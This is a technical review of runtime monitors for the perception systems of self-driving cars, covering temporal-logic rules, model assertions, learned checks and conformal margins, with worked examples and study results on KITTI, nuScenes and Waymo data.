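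They therefore concentrate on a fragment of the logic called "almost arbitrarily nested" formulas. In this fragment, once a formula freezes a second frame, it may no longer use anything it stored when it froze the first. A formula can still freeze one frame and compare every later frame with it, as the cyclist rule does. (TQTL's version of the rule appears to freeze the later frame *y* as well, but *y* is always just the frame under evaluation, so an STPL formula can leave it out.)

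The fragment forbids rules that compare three moments, such as a rule that an object's confidence in a third frame must lie between its confidences in two earlier ones. A more practical example is Requirement 11, which says that if an object leaves the image on the right and reappears within the next second, it must reappear on the right. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' software can evaluate this rule anyway, so a rule outside the fragment can still be usable, but it isn't guaranteed to be evaluated in polynomial time.

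Within the fragment, the frozen frames no longer cause an explosion in computation, but the monitor must still try every combination of objects. This stays manageable because realistic rules need few object variables, at most four or five in the researchers' examples.

The union of many overlapping boxes can break up into smaller rectangles, whose number may grow exponentially if the software keeps them in a simple list. The researchers suggest using a quadtree instead, which divides the image into quarters and divides those quarters again where necessary. The image's resolution then limits the number of pieces.

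### Working backwards through a recording

Offline, the monitor can start at the last frame and work back to the first. In the earlier five-frame example, p means that the module reports a cyclist, and q that her box touches the edge of the image. "p until q" is true in a frame if q is true there, or if p is true there and "p until q" is true in the next frame. The monitor can fill in this table from the top:

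| Frame | p | q | p until q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | yes | no | yes |

Each answer depends only on the current row and the one above it, so the monitor never has to search the whole recording again. Storing the answers to small problems and using them to solve larger ones is called dynamic programming. For a longer formula, the monitor evaluates the innermost parts first and then the parts that contain them. If the formula has object variables, the monitor stores an answer for each combination of objects, so five objects and three variables require 125 answers.

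Freezing a frame makes this slower, because the monitor must repeat the backward pass for every frame the formula might freeze. A recording of 200 frames needs 200 passes of up to 200 steps each, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the work.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues timed the method on an ordinary laptop, using 200 frames of Berkeley DeepDrive, another public collection of driving recordings. The frames contained up to 24 objects:

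| Requirement | Object variables nested | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All objects stay inside a given area | 1 | 0.008 s |
| Some object moves to the right in the next frame | 2 | 11.3 s |
| A vanished object must be hidden (Requirement 15) | 3 | 46.9 s |
| No box moves: compare each box with its frozen earlier position | 2 | 63.5 s |
| No box moves: compare the union of its positions with their intersection | 1 | 0.18 s |

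The last two rows are the same requirement written in two ways, but one took about 360 times as long to evaluate as the other. An engineer writing a rule for a car therefore has to consider how long the rule takes to evaluate as well as what it means.

Evaluation time grew with the number of objects about as fast as the theory predicts. For Requirement 15, which has three nested variables, doubling the number of objects should multiply the time by eight. On 25 frames of artificial data, evaluation took 0.06 seconds with 5 objects, 0.44 seconds with 10, 2.4 seconds with 20, and 20 seconds with 40.

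At 10 frames a second, 200 frames cover 20 seconds of driving, and the laptop took more than twice that long to check Requirement 15. This does not rule out online use, because an online monitor only has to evaluate a short buffer. Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider online monitoring practical for rules that cover a short, limited time.

### Inconsistent labels in KITTI

The largest set of errors that Hekmatnejad and colleagues report came from human labels. In the 21 recorded sequences of KITTI's tracking data, annotators marked the objects and how much of each was hidden from the camera. The researchers treated these labels as a perception module's output and used Requirement 15 to check the ones marked "largely occluded".

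The researchers found inconsistencies in 17 of the 21 sequences. In sequence 0008, which has 390 images, the monitor flagged frames 11, 15 and 261 in less than two seconds. Each of these frames contains a car labeled "largely occluded" that had been labeled "partly occluded" one frame earlier, and the researchers judged the new label inconsistent with how the annotators had used it elsewhere.

This result is useful because developers train and grade detectors on such labels, and few people would look through thousands of boxes for a mistake like this. But the check relies on the assumption that any object hiding the car has its own box. If a tree or wall without a box hides the car, the rule flags a correct label. Hekmatnejad and colleagues list the affected sequences but do not give the share of flagged labels that were wrong. The check also ran offline on human-produced data, so it does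 not estimate how many detector errors a monitor would catch on the road.

### Errors in the output of detectors

The first test of a detector with TQTL was in 2018 and used SqueezeDet, a small and fast camera detector, on a KITTI recording. According to *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, the output broke the five-frame cyclist rule because it contained no cyclist in frames 84 and 85. The same recording passed after Fainekos and colleagues relaxed the rule to accept a nearby pedestrian.

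In 2019, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues compared the object detectors SqueezeDet and YOLO in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*. They present the quality value of a formula as an alternative to the usual scores, which require labelled data. According to a news article from USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of them worked, the most common errors were missed objects and wrong classes, and ghost objects were also common. One detector misclassified a cyclist as a pedestrian when she was viewed from behind, because the bicycle's tyre looked like a thin vertical line from that angle. The article gives no error rates and mentions real-time monitoring only as a possible extension.

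A violation can point to the wrong object, as happens in the six KITTI frames that Hekmatnejad and colleagues use for their examples. One of their rules requires a new object to be present in the next two frames as well. Object 4, a pedestrian near the right of the image in frame 0, is missing from frame 1, so the rule fails. But frame 1 contains a pedestrian in almost the same place, labelled object 3, who is very probably the same person. The detection that actually vanished was the original object 3, a "pedestrian" inside the cyclist's box. The rule did not flag it because its label had been given to the pedestrian on the right. The researchers assigned these labels by hand and note that some are wrong. A tracker that mixes up identities on the road would cause the same kind of error.

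PerceMon has also processed video of pedestrians from MOT16, a public test set for trackers. According to a later version of *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, the monitors could detect that one person was about to hide another. The evidence is six example frames, with no count of correct and false warnings.

In *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions*, Mallick, Ghosal and colleagues (2023) ran two detectors on 10 short dashcam clips from YouTube, four in fog and six at night, each with a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. One detector was ordinary YOLO. The other was IA-YOLO, which first passes each image through filters that can remove fog, correct the colours or sharpen edges. A small network chooses the filter settings for each image.

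The rule was a lenient version of the cyclist rule. If the detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence of at least 0.3, the confidence in that pedestrian must stay above 0.25 for the next four frames. The researchers chose low thresholds because detectors do worse in bad weather. The clips had no labels, so they compared the detectors by the quality value of the formula:

| Clips | YOLO: clips that obey the rule | YOLO: quality values | IA-YOLO: clips that obey the rule | IA-YOLO: quality values |
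|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0 of 4 | −0.25 in all four | 4 of 4 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| Night | 4 of 6 | −0.25 to 0.29 | 6 of 6 | 0.18 to 0.58 |

All six of YOLO's failures have a value of exactly −0.25. A confidence of zero would give this value (0 − 0.25 = −0.25), so YOLO probably lost the pedestrian completely in these clips. IA-YOLO's values are all positive, although Mallick and colleagues also mention cases in which it fell below the required confidence for a frame.

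These results are good evidence that the filters make detections steadier, but weaker evidence that the detections are correct. A detector with a steady position error would still satisfy the rule, as would one that never reported the pedestrian. Ten clips chosen by the researchers are also too few to estimate how often either detector would fail in fog.

Mallick and colleagues ran the filters on every image, but they hope to save time by using them only on frames where the monitor finds a violation. The monitor would then help to correct the detector while it runs. But their rule looks four frames ahead, so at 10 frames a second, a monitor that waits for the full window could switch the filters on as much as 0.3 seconds after the detector loses a newly detected pedestrian.

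## What are model assertions, and how often are they right?

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) introduced model assertions, short programs that engineers can write instead of temporal-logic formulas. The name comes from program assertions, lines that programmers have added to their code since the 1940s to check that a value makes sense.

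### A function that returns a score

A model assertion takes recent inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score. A score of 0 is an abstention, so it is not evidence that the output is correct. Higher scores mean more severe suspected errors, but they are not probabilities and are used only to rank those errors.

One of their examples compares a car's lidar detector with its camera detector. In the programming language Python, it amounts to this:

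```
def agree(lidar_boxes, camera_boxes):
    unmatched = [box for box in lidar_boxes
                 if not overlaps_any(box, camera_boxes)]
    return len(unmatched)
```

After other code projects the three-dimensional lidar boxes onto the camera image, the function counts the lidar boxes that overlap no camera box and returns the count as its score. If the lidar detector reports three cars and the camera detector has a box for only one of them, the score is 2. This simple version loops over only the lidar boxes, so a car that only the camera detector reports does not raise the score. Catching that case requires a second loop over the camera boxes.

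Most programmers can write such a function without learning a new notation. It can also use the image, whereas the temporal-logic rules work on object lists. But a formula has a mathematical definition of when it holds, so two tools that implement the same logic correctly must give the same result. A Python function is defined only by its code, so what it does in the last frame of a recording, for example, depends on how the programmer wrote it. For many formulas, a tool can also work out in advance how many frames the check needs and how long it will run, but there is no general way to do this for Python functions. Kang and colleagues think that some rules about time would be easier to express in a specialised language.

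### The consistency interface

Many useful assertions have the same form: something about an object should stay the same over time. For these, the engineer doesn't have to write the whole check. OMG, the researchers' software library, generates it from three settings:

- an identifier function, which returns a label for each output, such as a track identity
- an attributes function, which returns the properties that should stay the same for that label, such as the class
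- a time threshold T, in seconds.

OMG generates a version of the cyclist rule when the track identity is the identifier and the class is the attribute. If the model labels object 2 a cyclist in four frames and a pedestrian in one, the assertion fails.

The threshold T produces the flicker rule. For each identifier, OMG records whether the object is present in each frame, and counts a transition whenever it appears or disappears. By default, at most one transition may happen within T seconds. Suppose the detector runs at 10 frames a second, T is 0.5 seconds, and a car's record looks like this:

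| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car present | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Transition | | | disappears | appears | |

The two transitions are 0.1 seconds apart, so the car has flickered. An object that appears for only a frame or two and then disappears also breaks the rule. The researchers call the assertion that checks for this "appear", and it can catch short-lived ghost objects.

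As with PerceMon's rule about confident objects, a flicker alarm comes only when the object returns.

OMG also proposes corrections. When an object's attribute is inconsistent across frames, OMG proposes changing it to the most common value. If the detector labels a cyclist correctly in four frames and as a pedestrian in one, the proposed correction is to change "pedestrian" to "cyclist". This works only if the detector is right in most of the frames. If it labels her a pedestrian in three frames out of five, OMG proposes changing the two correct labels. For a missing box, the engineer has to supply a function that fills the gap, for example by averaging the positions in the neighbouring frames. If the centre of a car's box is at pixel 400 in frame 1 and pixel 420 in frame 3, the new box in frame 2 is centred on pixel 410. Averaging needs a later frame, so it suits recordings better than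 live use in a moving car.

### Four assertions and 50 alarms each

Kang and colleagues tested four assertions for road scenes on two datasets. The first was night-time video of a street, on which they ran SSD, a camera detector trained on still photographs. The second was nuScenes, on which they ran SSD alongside a lidar detector. They looked only for vehicles, so the results don't cover cyclists or pedestrians.

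For each assertion they drew 50 random alarms and checked by hand whether the detector had really made an error:

| Assertion | Raises an alarm when | Data | Lines of code, with helper functions | Alarms with a real detector error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flicker | an object vanishes and soon returns | street video | 60 | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| appear | an object is present only briefly | street video | 35 | 44 of 50 (88%) |
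| multibox | three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | both | 28 | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| agree | lidar and camera boxes do not match | nuScenes | 28 | 49 of 50 (98%) |

The last column is precision, the share of alarms that are right. The eight wrong alarms from flicker and appear came from the code that decides which boxes belong to the same vehicle. The street video doesn't come with vehicle identities, so the code gives each new box an identifier and tries to carry it from frame to frame. If that fails, one continuously visible car looks like two cars that each appeared briefly.

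Some of the errors that the assertions caught had high confidence scores. Kang and colleagues ranked all boxes in the street video by confidence and found such errors as high as the 94th percentile, so a monitor that looks for low confidence would miss them. For flicker, the missing box has no score, so they used the average score of the boxes around it.

All 50 of the multibox alarms checked were correct, which by the usual 95 per cent standard rules out only false-alarm shares above about 6 per cent. If 6 per cent of its alarms were false, a random sample of 50 would still contain no false alarm about 4.5 per cent of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). For appear, 44 correct alarms out of 50 are compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 76 to 94 per cent.

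Precision also depends on how often the detector makes errors. SSD did very poorly on nuScenes, so nearly all its disagreements with the lidar detector involved a real error. Suppose "agree" raises 100 alarms, of which 98 are correct. If a better camera detector made a tenth as many errors and the number of false alarms stayed the same, about 10 correct alarms and two false ones would remain. Precision would fall to about 83 per cent, even though the assertion had not changed.

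The larger gap is in recall, the share of all errors that raise an alarm, which Kang and colleagues did not measure for the detectors. Their only recall figure is for human labels. The labelling company Scale AI drew 469 boxes in 1,000 random frames of the street video, and 32 had the wrong class. An assertion that followed each vehicle through the video and compared its labels caught four of the 32, or 12.5 per cent. Such a check misses a truck that annotators label as a car every time, because the labels agree. Detectors may make this kind of consistent error more or less often than people do, and we can't tell which from the precision figures.

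The flicker and appear assertions could not run on nuScenes because the researchers had only two frames a second. At that rate, a car's boxes in successive frames may not overlap, so a program that matches boxes by overlap could lose track of the car. The study therefore has no driving results for these two assertions, which are the ones that most resemble the temporal-logic rules. The researchers also say they did not thoroughly evaluate any of the assertions in a real-time system.

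### Retraining on the proposed corrections

The proposed corrections can also serve as training data. Kang and colleagues measured the benefit in mAP (mean average precision), the usual score for detectors.

To calculate mAP, researchers sort all detections of one class by confidence and go down the list. A detection counts as correct if its overlap with a labelled box is high enough, commonly at least 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. At each correct detection, researchers compute the precision, which is the fraction of detections so far that are correct. Suppose a scene contains four cars and the detector reports five, of which the first, second and fourth on the list are correct. The precision is 1 at the first car found, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth car, which counts as 0. The average precision is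 (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. The mean over all classes is the mAP, which researchers often write as a percentage.

For the street video, Kang and colleagues retrained SSD on 750 frames that had triggered the flicker assertion and 250 random ones, using OMG's corrections as labels. The mAP rose from 34.4 to 49.9 on video from a different day. This is a large gain without any new human labels, but the assertion may not account for all of it. SSD had learned from ordinary photographs, so extra training on any frames of this street at night may have helped. The researchers do not report a comparison with 1,000 randomly chosen frames.

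On nuScenes, retraining raised the camera detector's mAP from 10.6 to 14.1, but the detector was still weak. The program made the new labels by projecting the lidar detector's boxes onto the images. The lidar detector had learned from 350 scenes labelled by people, so this method transfers human labelling from one sensor to another.

Assertions can also help choose which frames people should label. On the street video, a selection method that favours frames with alarms reached an mAP of 62 with 40 per cent fewer labels than random selection or selection by low confidence. Each trial ran only twice because labels are expensive.

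### What two detectors can reveal about each other

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, describe model assertions as constraints on the output of a single module, and Antonante and colleagues repeat this in 2022. The description fits "flicker", "appear" and "multibox", but not "agree", which uses the boxes of two detectors and is therefore a cross-module check. Kang and colleagues also list agreement between overlapping cameras among their types of assertion. Their library does not combine the results of many such checks to work out which module is at fault. In one of their examples, both detectors are at fault, since the camera detector misses a car on the right and the lidar detector makes a truck on the left too large.

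A later data set makes it possible to estimate how much such a comparison could catch. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a modern camera detector and a modern lidar detector separately on nuScenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. "Agree" can reveal a missed object only if the other detector found it. The last column gives the share of missed objects for which this is true:

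| Objects | Both found it | Only one found it | Neither found it | Misses that a comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 50% |
| Up to 10 m away | 70.9% | 23.9% | 5.2% | 82% |
| 10 to 30 m | 46.2% | 34.1% | 19.7% | 63% |
| 30 to 50 m | 30.2% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 50% |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 22.6% | 58.3% | 28% |
| Bicycles, any distance | 21.3% | 32.7% | 46.0% | 42% |

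Even a perfect "agree" assertion would reveal only half of the missed objects. The share is higher near the car, where errors are most urgent, and lower for bicycles. The one-way version in the code above would reveal even fewer, because it does not flag the 8.6 per cent of objects that only the camera detector found.

The assertion would also raise alarms almost constantly. The recordings contain about 31 labelled objects per frame, so by these figures the two detectors disagree about roughly 10 real objects in every frame, before any ghost objects. Nearly all of those alarms would be right, since one detector really has missed something, and a car still couldn't brake for them. An engineer would have to limit the check to objects in or near the car's path, or to disagreements that last. (Cao and colleagues count a badly placed box as a miss, and their objects include traffic cones, so a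 looser check on vehicles alone would disagree less often.)

Cost is another limit. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that it is not always worth fitting extra sensors to a production car just to monitor the existing ones.

### Rules learned from data

To write assertions by hand, engineers have to think of the errors the assertions should catch. Tesla's engineers spent four months developing more than 200 similar checks, called triggers, which pick out recordings where the detector probably needs correction, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021). Some triggers looked for disagreement between cameras, or between a camera and the radar. The network under test ran silently in customers' cars, and the triggers supplied new training data. Andrej Karpathy, who led the work, doubted that software could generate triggers, because a person has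 to realise that, for example, tunnel entrances are difficult.

Kang, Arechiga and colleagues used model assertions at a large developer of self-driving cars. They found that the rules were hard to write and that a higher severity score did not reliably mean that an error was more likely. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) presents Fixy, their system for automating part of the work. The engineer specifies only which quantities matter, such as the volume of a box or an object's speed, and Fixy then learns from existing labels which values are common.

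In one of their examples, human annotators missed a truck that a detector reported in two frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres a second. Fixy might give these values likelihoods of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21. The track's score is the average of their natural logarithms, −1.17. Tracks with more unusual volumes or speeds get lower scores. To find missing labels, Fixy looks for high-scoring tracks that have no human label, since a steady, truck-sized object is probably a truck. To find detector errors, it looks for low-scoring tracks instead.

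In the search for missing labels, the researchers checked the 10 highest-ranked suspected errors per scene. On driving data from Lyft, 69 per cent of those Fixy flagged were real errors, against 32 per cent for a hand-written consistency assertion with its alarms in random order and 39 per cent with the alarms sorted by the detector's confidence. On the developer's own data the figures were 76, 49 and 71 per cent, so sorting by confidence removed most of Fixy's lead there. In the one 15-second scene that the researchers searched exhaustively, Fixy had found 18 of the 24 objects without labels, a recall of 75 per cent, but a single scene is weak evidence.

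Fixy also found detector errors that the three hand-written assertions, flicker, appear and multibox, had missed. After the researchers removed everything those assertions caught in five Lyft scenes, 82 per cent of Fixy's top-ranked candidates were real errors, some with a confidence as high as 95 per cent. Many were tracks that had no gaps and lasted more than two frames but had implausible boxes. The test did not measure what share of errors the assertions miss.

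The annotators also missed a motorcycle close to the car that was visible for only a fraction of a second between other vehicles. If a detector correctly reported this motorcycle, an "appear" assertion with T set to one second would flag the detection, and OMG might propose to delete it. Learned rules can similarly flag a real but unusual vehicle because its size or speed is unlikely.

Fixy processes a 15-second scene in under five seconds, but it ranks errors in recordings for human auditors and does not monitor a moving car. A more recent system is closer to a runtime monitor. In *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise the labels in a detector's training data by image region and filter out detections that do not fit. They also check for consistency between frames, and report that the two methods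 together identified most abnormal detections in public data sets.

Recent work also uses assertions for purposes other than monitoring a car as it drives. *Inconsistency-based Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection* (2025) mirrors or slightly shifts a lidar point cloud and runs the detector again. If the number of boxes changes, the recording is a good candidate for human labelling. Outside driving, *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) quotes practitioners who, when they have no ground truth, check predictions against what they know of the subject. Often they simply check whether a model predicts an event about as often as it normally happens, and some teams would like to add rules for specific situations.

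### Filling the gaps while the car drives

Flicker is still common in current detectors. In *Albireo*, Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors on 200 dashcam clips from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection, at five frames a second. In 56 to 61 per cent of the frames on which a detector ran, at least one object the system was already following had no matching detection. Some of these objects had gone out of sight, for example behind a van, so the figure is an upper limit on flicker.

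Albireo fills such gaps without waiting for later frames. It predicts each object's next position from its recent movement and outputs the predicted box if the detector fails to report the object. It does this only if the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5, and for at most two frames in a row (0.4 seconds in this test). With one of the detectors, filling the gaps raised average precision to 0.617, from 0.577 when objects were dropped as soon as the detector missed them. Running the detector alone on every frame scored 0.609, so the net gain was small, but Albireo skipped the detector on 19 per cent of frames to save energy.

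When Taherin and colleagues allowed predicted boxes for five or eight frames, accuracy fell because boxes remained after their objects had moved or gone. The correction also removes flicker from Albireo's output, so later checks on that output can't detect it. An engineer who wants flicker alarms has to apply the assertion to the detector's original boxes.

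## Which errors pass every check on a single module?

The checks described so far compare a module's outputs with one another or with what is physically possible, so an error that is consistent and plausible can pass all of them. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in every frame breaks no continuity rule. Other errors pass because a rule never applied, because its formula was faulty, or because the tracker mixed up two objects.

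### Errors that stay the same

A rule that begins with ∀id ("for every object ID") never checks a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame, because that pedestrian has no ID. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume, for nearly all the requirements they formalise, that the object detector always detects objects.

A detector can also label a cyclist a pedestrian in every frame. Her class then never changes and her bounding box moves smoothly, so the output passes checks for consistency between frames. A rule about size or speed might catch the error, since few pedestrians move at 20 km/h, but not if she is riding slowly and the camera sees her from behind.

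An error is likely to persist if its cause does. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five camera detectors on stop signs, mostly in simulation, and found that poor light, such as from fog or a low sun, affected them most. Fog hardly changes between frames, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame may well miss it in the following ones.

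A late detection can also look regular. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 48 km/h with a one-second reaction time needs 26 metres for a comfortable stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. Suppose a detector first reports a stop sign at 35 metres, with a low confidence that rises by a few hundredths each frame. This output satisfies PerceMon's rule about confident objects, but on a wet road the car is already too close to stop comfortably.

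A monitor needs information from outside the object list to detect a missing object. TRIM, the monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, takes it from the activations of the lidar detector CenterPoint. Each layer of CenterPoint computes a stack of maps called channels. The best version of TRIM uses two layers, with 128 and 256 channels, and reduces each channel to its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. This gives five numbers per channel, or 1,920 per frame.

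Yatbaz and colleagues trained the second network, which turns these numbers into a warning, on 22,507 labelled frames and left CenterPoint itself unchanged. Because their labels also count a wrong class or a large position error as a miss, TRIM could respond to any of these steady errors, but the signal is weak:

| Frames with a miss that TRIM flags | Frames without a miss that it also flags | Alarms that are right |
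|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

The last column takes into account that only about 15 per cent of the test frames contained a miss. If TRIM is set to flag 80 per cent of the misses, an alarm raises the chance that a frame contains a miss from 15 to only 22 per cent.

Using four frames instead of one helped a little, cutting the share of good frames flagged from 82 to 76 per cent at the 95 per cent setting. A version of TRIM that also used a third layer was about as good at predicting a miss half a second ahead as at detecting a current one. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that persistent errors may partly explain this, since a detector that misses a pedestrian now may still miss the same pedestrian half a second later. The second network takes only 0.16 milliseconds per evaluation on an ordinary processor.

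A monitor can also check for conditions in which a detector tends to fail. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) groups dashcam images by weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast. Its monitor learns whether the camera detector is reliable for each group, and an engineer can read the resulting rules. The paper compares this monitor with other learned monitors on a dangerous case, in which the detector misses a car that has stopped ahead.

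A neural network caught most of these misses, which occurred in roughly half a per cent of the images, but it raised false alarms on 77 per cent of all images. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor raised false alarms on only 3 per cent, which they count as a success because the car stays available. But it caught none of the dangerous misses, so its measured safety gain was zero. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been equally safe and had fewer false alarms. The researchers attribute the result to limited room for improvement, because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was least reliable. The test also included only about a dozen dangerous misses, too few to rank the monitors with confidence.

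### Rules that never apply

If the condition that triggers a rule never arises, the rule counts as obeyed although the monitor has tested nothing. This is vacuous satisfaction.

Requirement 12 from Hekmatnejad and colleagues is an example. If the module reports a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8, then for the next second that confidence must stay above 0.7 and the pedestrian's box must not overlap any other. Their six KITTI frames satisfy this rule only because no pedestrian in them has a confidence above 0.8. The highest is exactly 0.80, for object 2 in frame 4.

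Changing "above 0.8" to "at least 0.8" reverses the verdict. The rule then applies to object 2, which the module reports one frame later as a cyclist with a confidence of 0.62. The pedestrian box has barely moved, but its identity is now 3. The box has a confidence of 0.68 and overlaps the cyclist's box, so the rule would fail even if the tracker had kept the right identity.

Requirement 15, about objects that vanish away from the image border, holds vacuously in the same six frames because, as Hekmatnejad and colleagues explain, all the objects are close to the borders.

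TQTL's quality values can make a vacuous pass look better than a real one. For example, a rule might require that a cyclist detected with confidence above 0.7 stay above 0.6 for the next five frames. If a detector reports her at a steady 0.75, the recording gets a value of 0.15, the margin above 0.6. A weaker detector that reports her at a steady 0.40 never triggers the rule. The if-part then has the value 0.40 − 0.7 = −0.3, and negating it gives the implication a value of +0.3, twice the better detector's value.

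Giving the monitor a third result, "not triggered", and counting how often each result occurs would partly solve this problem. For Requirement 12, the engineer would see zero triggers in the six frames and know that the rule passed only because it never applied. A zero is harder to interpret on the road, because a motorway without pedestrians produces the same count as a detector whose confidence has dropped in fog. The engineer could compare the count with what is normal for the place. If the rule usually applies dozens of times a minute on a shopping street, a minute without any triggers is worth investigating.

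### Formulas that do not match their sentences

The rule itself can also be wrong. In words, PerceMon's rule for smooth trajectories requires every box to overlap sufficiently with its previous position. Without its frame markers, the formula that Balakrishnan and colleagues printed looks like this:

```
∀id1. ⊖ ∃id2. ( id1 = id2 ⇒ overlap )
```

It requires the previous frame to contain some object such that, if it is the same object, the boxes overlap. Any other object meets this condition, because the "if" is false for it. Suppose the previous frame contained a cyclist and a parked car, and the cyclist's box has since jumped across the image. To check the cyclist, the monitor tries both objects as id2:

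| Object in the previous frame | Same identity? | Boxes overlap? | With "if" (as printed) | With "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cyclist | yes | no | false | false |
| 2, parked car | no | no | true | false |
| Does at least one object pass? | | | yes, so no alarm | no, so an alarm |

As printed, the formula can fail for an object only if the previous frame was empty or contained that object alone. There are two ways to repair it:

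```
∀id1. ⊖ ∃id2. ( id1 = id2 ∧ overlap )
∀id1. ⊖ ∀id2. ( id1 = id2 ⇒ overlap )
```

The upper version replaces "if" with "and". It raises an alarm for every new object, since a new object has no box in the previous frame. The lower version keeps "if" but replaces "there exists" with "for all", and it accepts new objects.

Balakrishnan and colleagues use "and" correctly in their rule about confident objects, so the error may be a misprint. Their timing results could not have revealed the error. Hekmatnejad and colleagues print the same combination of "there exists" and "if" in a general template, but not in their numbered requirements.

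A faulty formula can also be too strict. The formula that Hekmatnejad and colleagues published for Requirement 1 requires an object that starts without a class to have one within the first second, and then to remain present with a class in every later frame. A pedestrian who is classified in time but later walks out of the picture violates this formula, even though the detector made no mistake.

Engineers can find such faults by trying each formula on a few invented frames, some of which should pass and some of which should fail. The printed version of PerceMon's formula works correctly when there is only one object, so a test with one jumping cyclist would not expose its fault, but adding a parked car would.

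### Rules that rely on the tracker

If the tracker swaps two identities, a rule that relies on them compares two different objects. The KITTI frames contain a real change of class and a swap that looks just like one:

| Frames | Object 2 before | Object 2 after | Overlap of the two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | cyclist, 0.57 | pedestrian, 0.65 | 76% |
| 3 and 4 | cyclist, 0.59 | pedestrian, 0.80 | 43% |

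Between frames 1 and 2, the box stays in almost the same place, but the detector changes its class. Between frames 3 and 4, the identity moves to a different box. The cyclist's box has vanished in frame 4, and the pedestrian's box overlaps by 82 per cent with the box that was object 3 in frame 3. Both cases break the rule that an object must keep its class. In the second case, the detector's actual error is a missed cyclist, so an engineer who investigates the classifier is examining the wrong part of the system.

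Wrong identities can also prevent a rule from applying to an event it covers. Requirement 11, for example, covers objects that leave the image on the right. A pedestrian on the right of the KITTI frames moves towards the edge and is gone by frame 4, so the rule should apply to her. But her identity changes from 3 to 5 in frame 3, and identity 3 goes to a box near the middle of the image. Object 3 therefore appears to have moved 370 pixels to the left, so the rule does not apply and the monitor counts it as obeyed.

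When object identities are unreliable, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that the monitor instead look for a later object of the same class whose box overlaps the earlier box. This works only if the frame rate is high enough for the boxes to overlap. The monitor also cannot check whether an object keeps its class, because it considers only objects whose class has stayed the same. If the engineer drops the class condition, a pedestrian who walks in front of a cyclist may trigger a false alarm.

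### Estimates from images, with a margin

A more recent approach uses a separate network to estimate the quantities in a rule, such as the free distance ahead of the car, directly from images. It doesn't use the object list, so a swapped identity cannot affect the result. The estimates are uncertain, so a method called conformal prediction gives them a statistical margin.

Suppose an engineer has 99 driving scenes for which the true free distance is known. She takes one random moment from each, records by how much the network overestimated the distance, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same kind of scene, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among them, so the chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest error is 90 per cent. The monitor can therefore subtract the 90th smallest error from each new estimate as a safety margin.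 If that error is 1.9 metres and the network estimates a free distance of 12 metres, the lower bound is 10.1 metres. Such bounds hold at least 90 per cent of the time. In general, for *n* errors and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the error whose position in the sorted list is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The method makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but it requires them to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors recorded in summer would not give a valid margin for driving in snow. Neighbouring frames from a single drive are also a poor substitute for separate scenes, because their errors are similar.

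In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), Hoxha, Schön and colleagues applied this method to Waymo's public driving data. They trained their monitors on 50,000 scenes of 8.8 seconds each, used 1,066 others to set the margins, and tested on another 567. After training, the same network can be used for many rules, because each rule combines the same set of estimates through minimums and maximums.

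A monitor certifies a moment as safe if the rule still holds after it subtracts the margin. Otherwise the result is "uncertain". These are the results of the monitor that certified more moments, for rules that must hold over five time steps (the researchers label three of the safety-critical quantities *s*, *τ* and *h*):

| Rule | Moments when the rule really held | Moments certified as safe | Real violations certified as safe |
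|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance in front | 100% | 97% | no violations to test |
| *s* | 96% | 85% | 31.9% |
| *τ* | 62% | 33% | 7.4% |
| *h* | 40% | 21% | 2.0% |
| *s*, *τ* and *h* together | 34% | 3% | 0.2% |

The estimates stayed within their margins more than 90 per cent of the time for every rule, as the theory guarantees. Yet the monitor certified almost a third of the real violations of rule *s* as safe. This is possible because the guarantee covers all moments together, and rule *s* was broken in only 4 per cent of them. A monitor could certify every violation as safe and still be right 96 per cent of the time.

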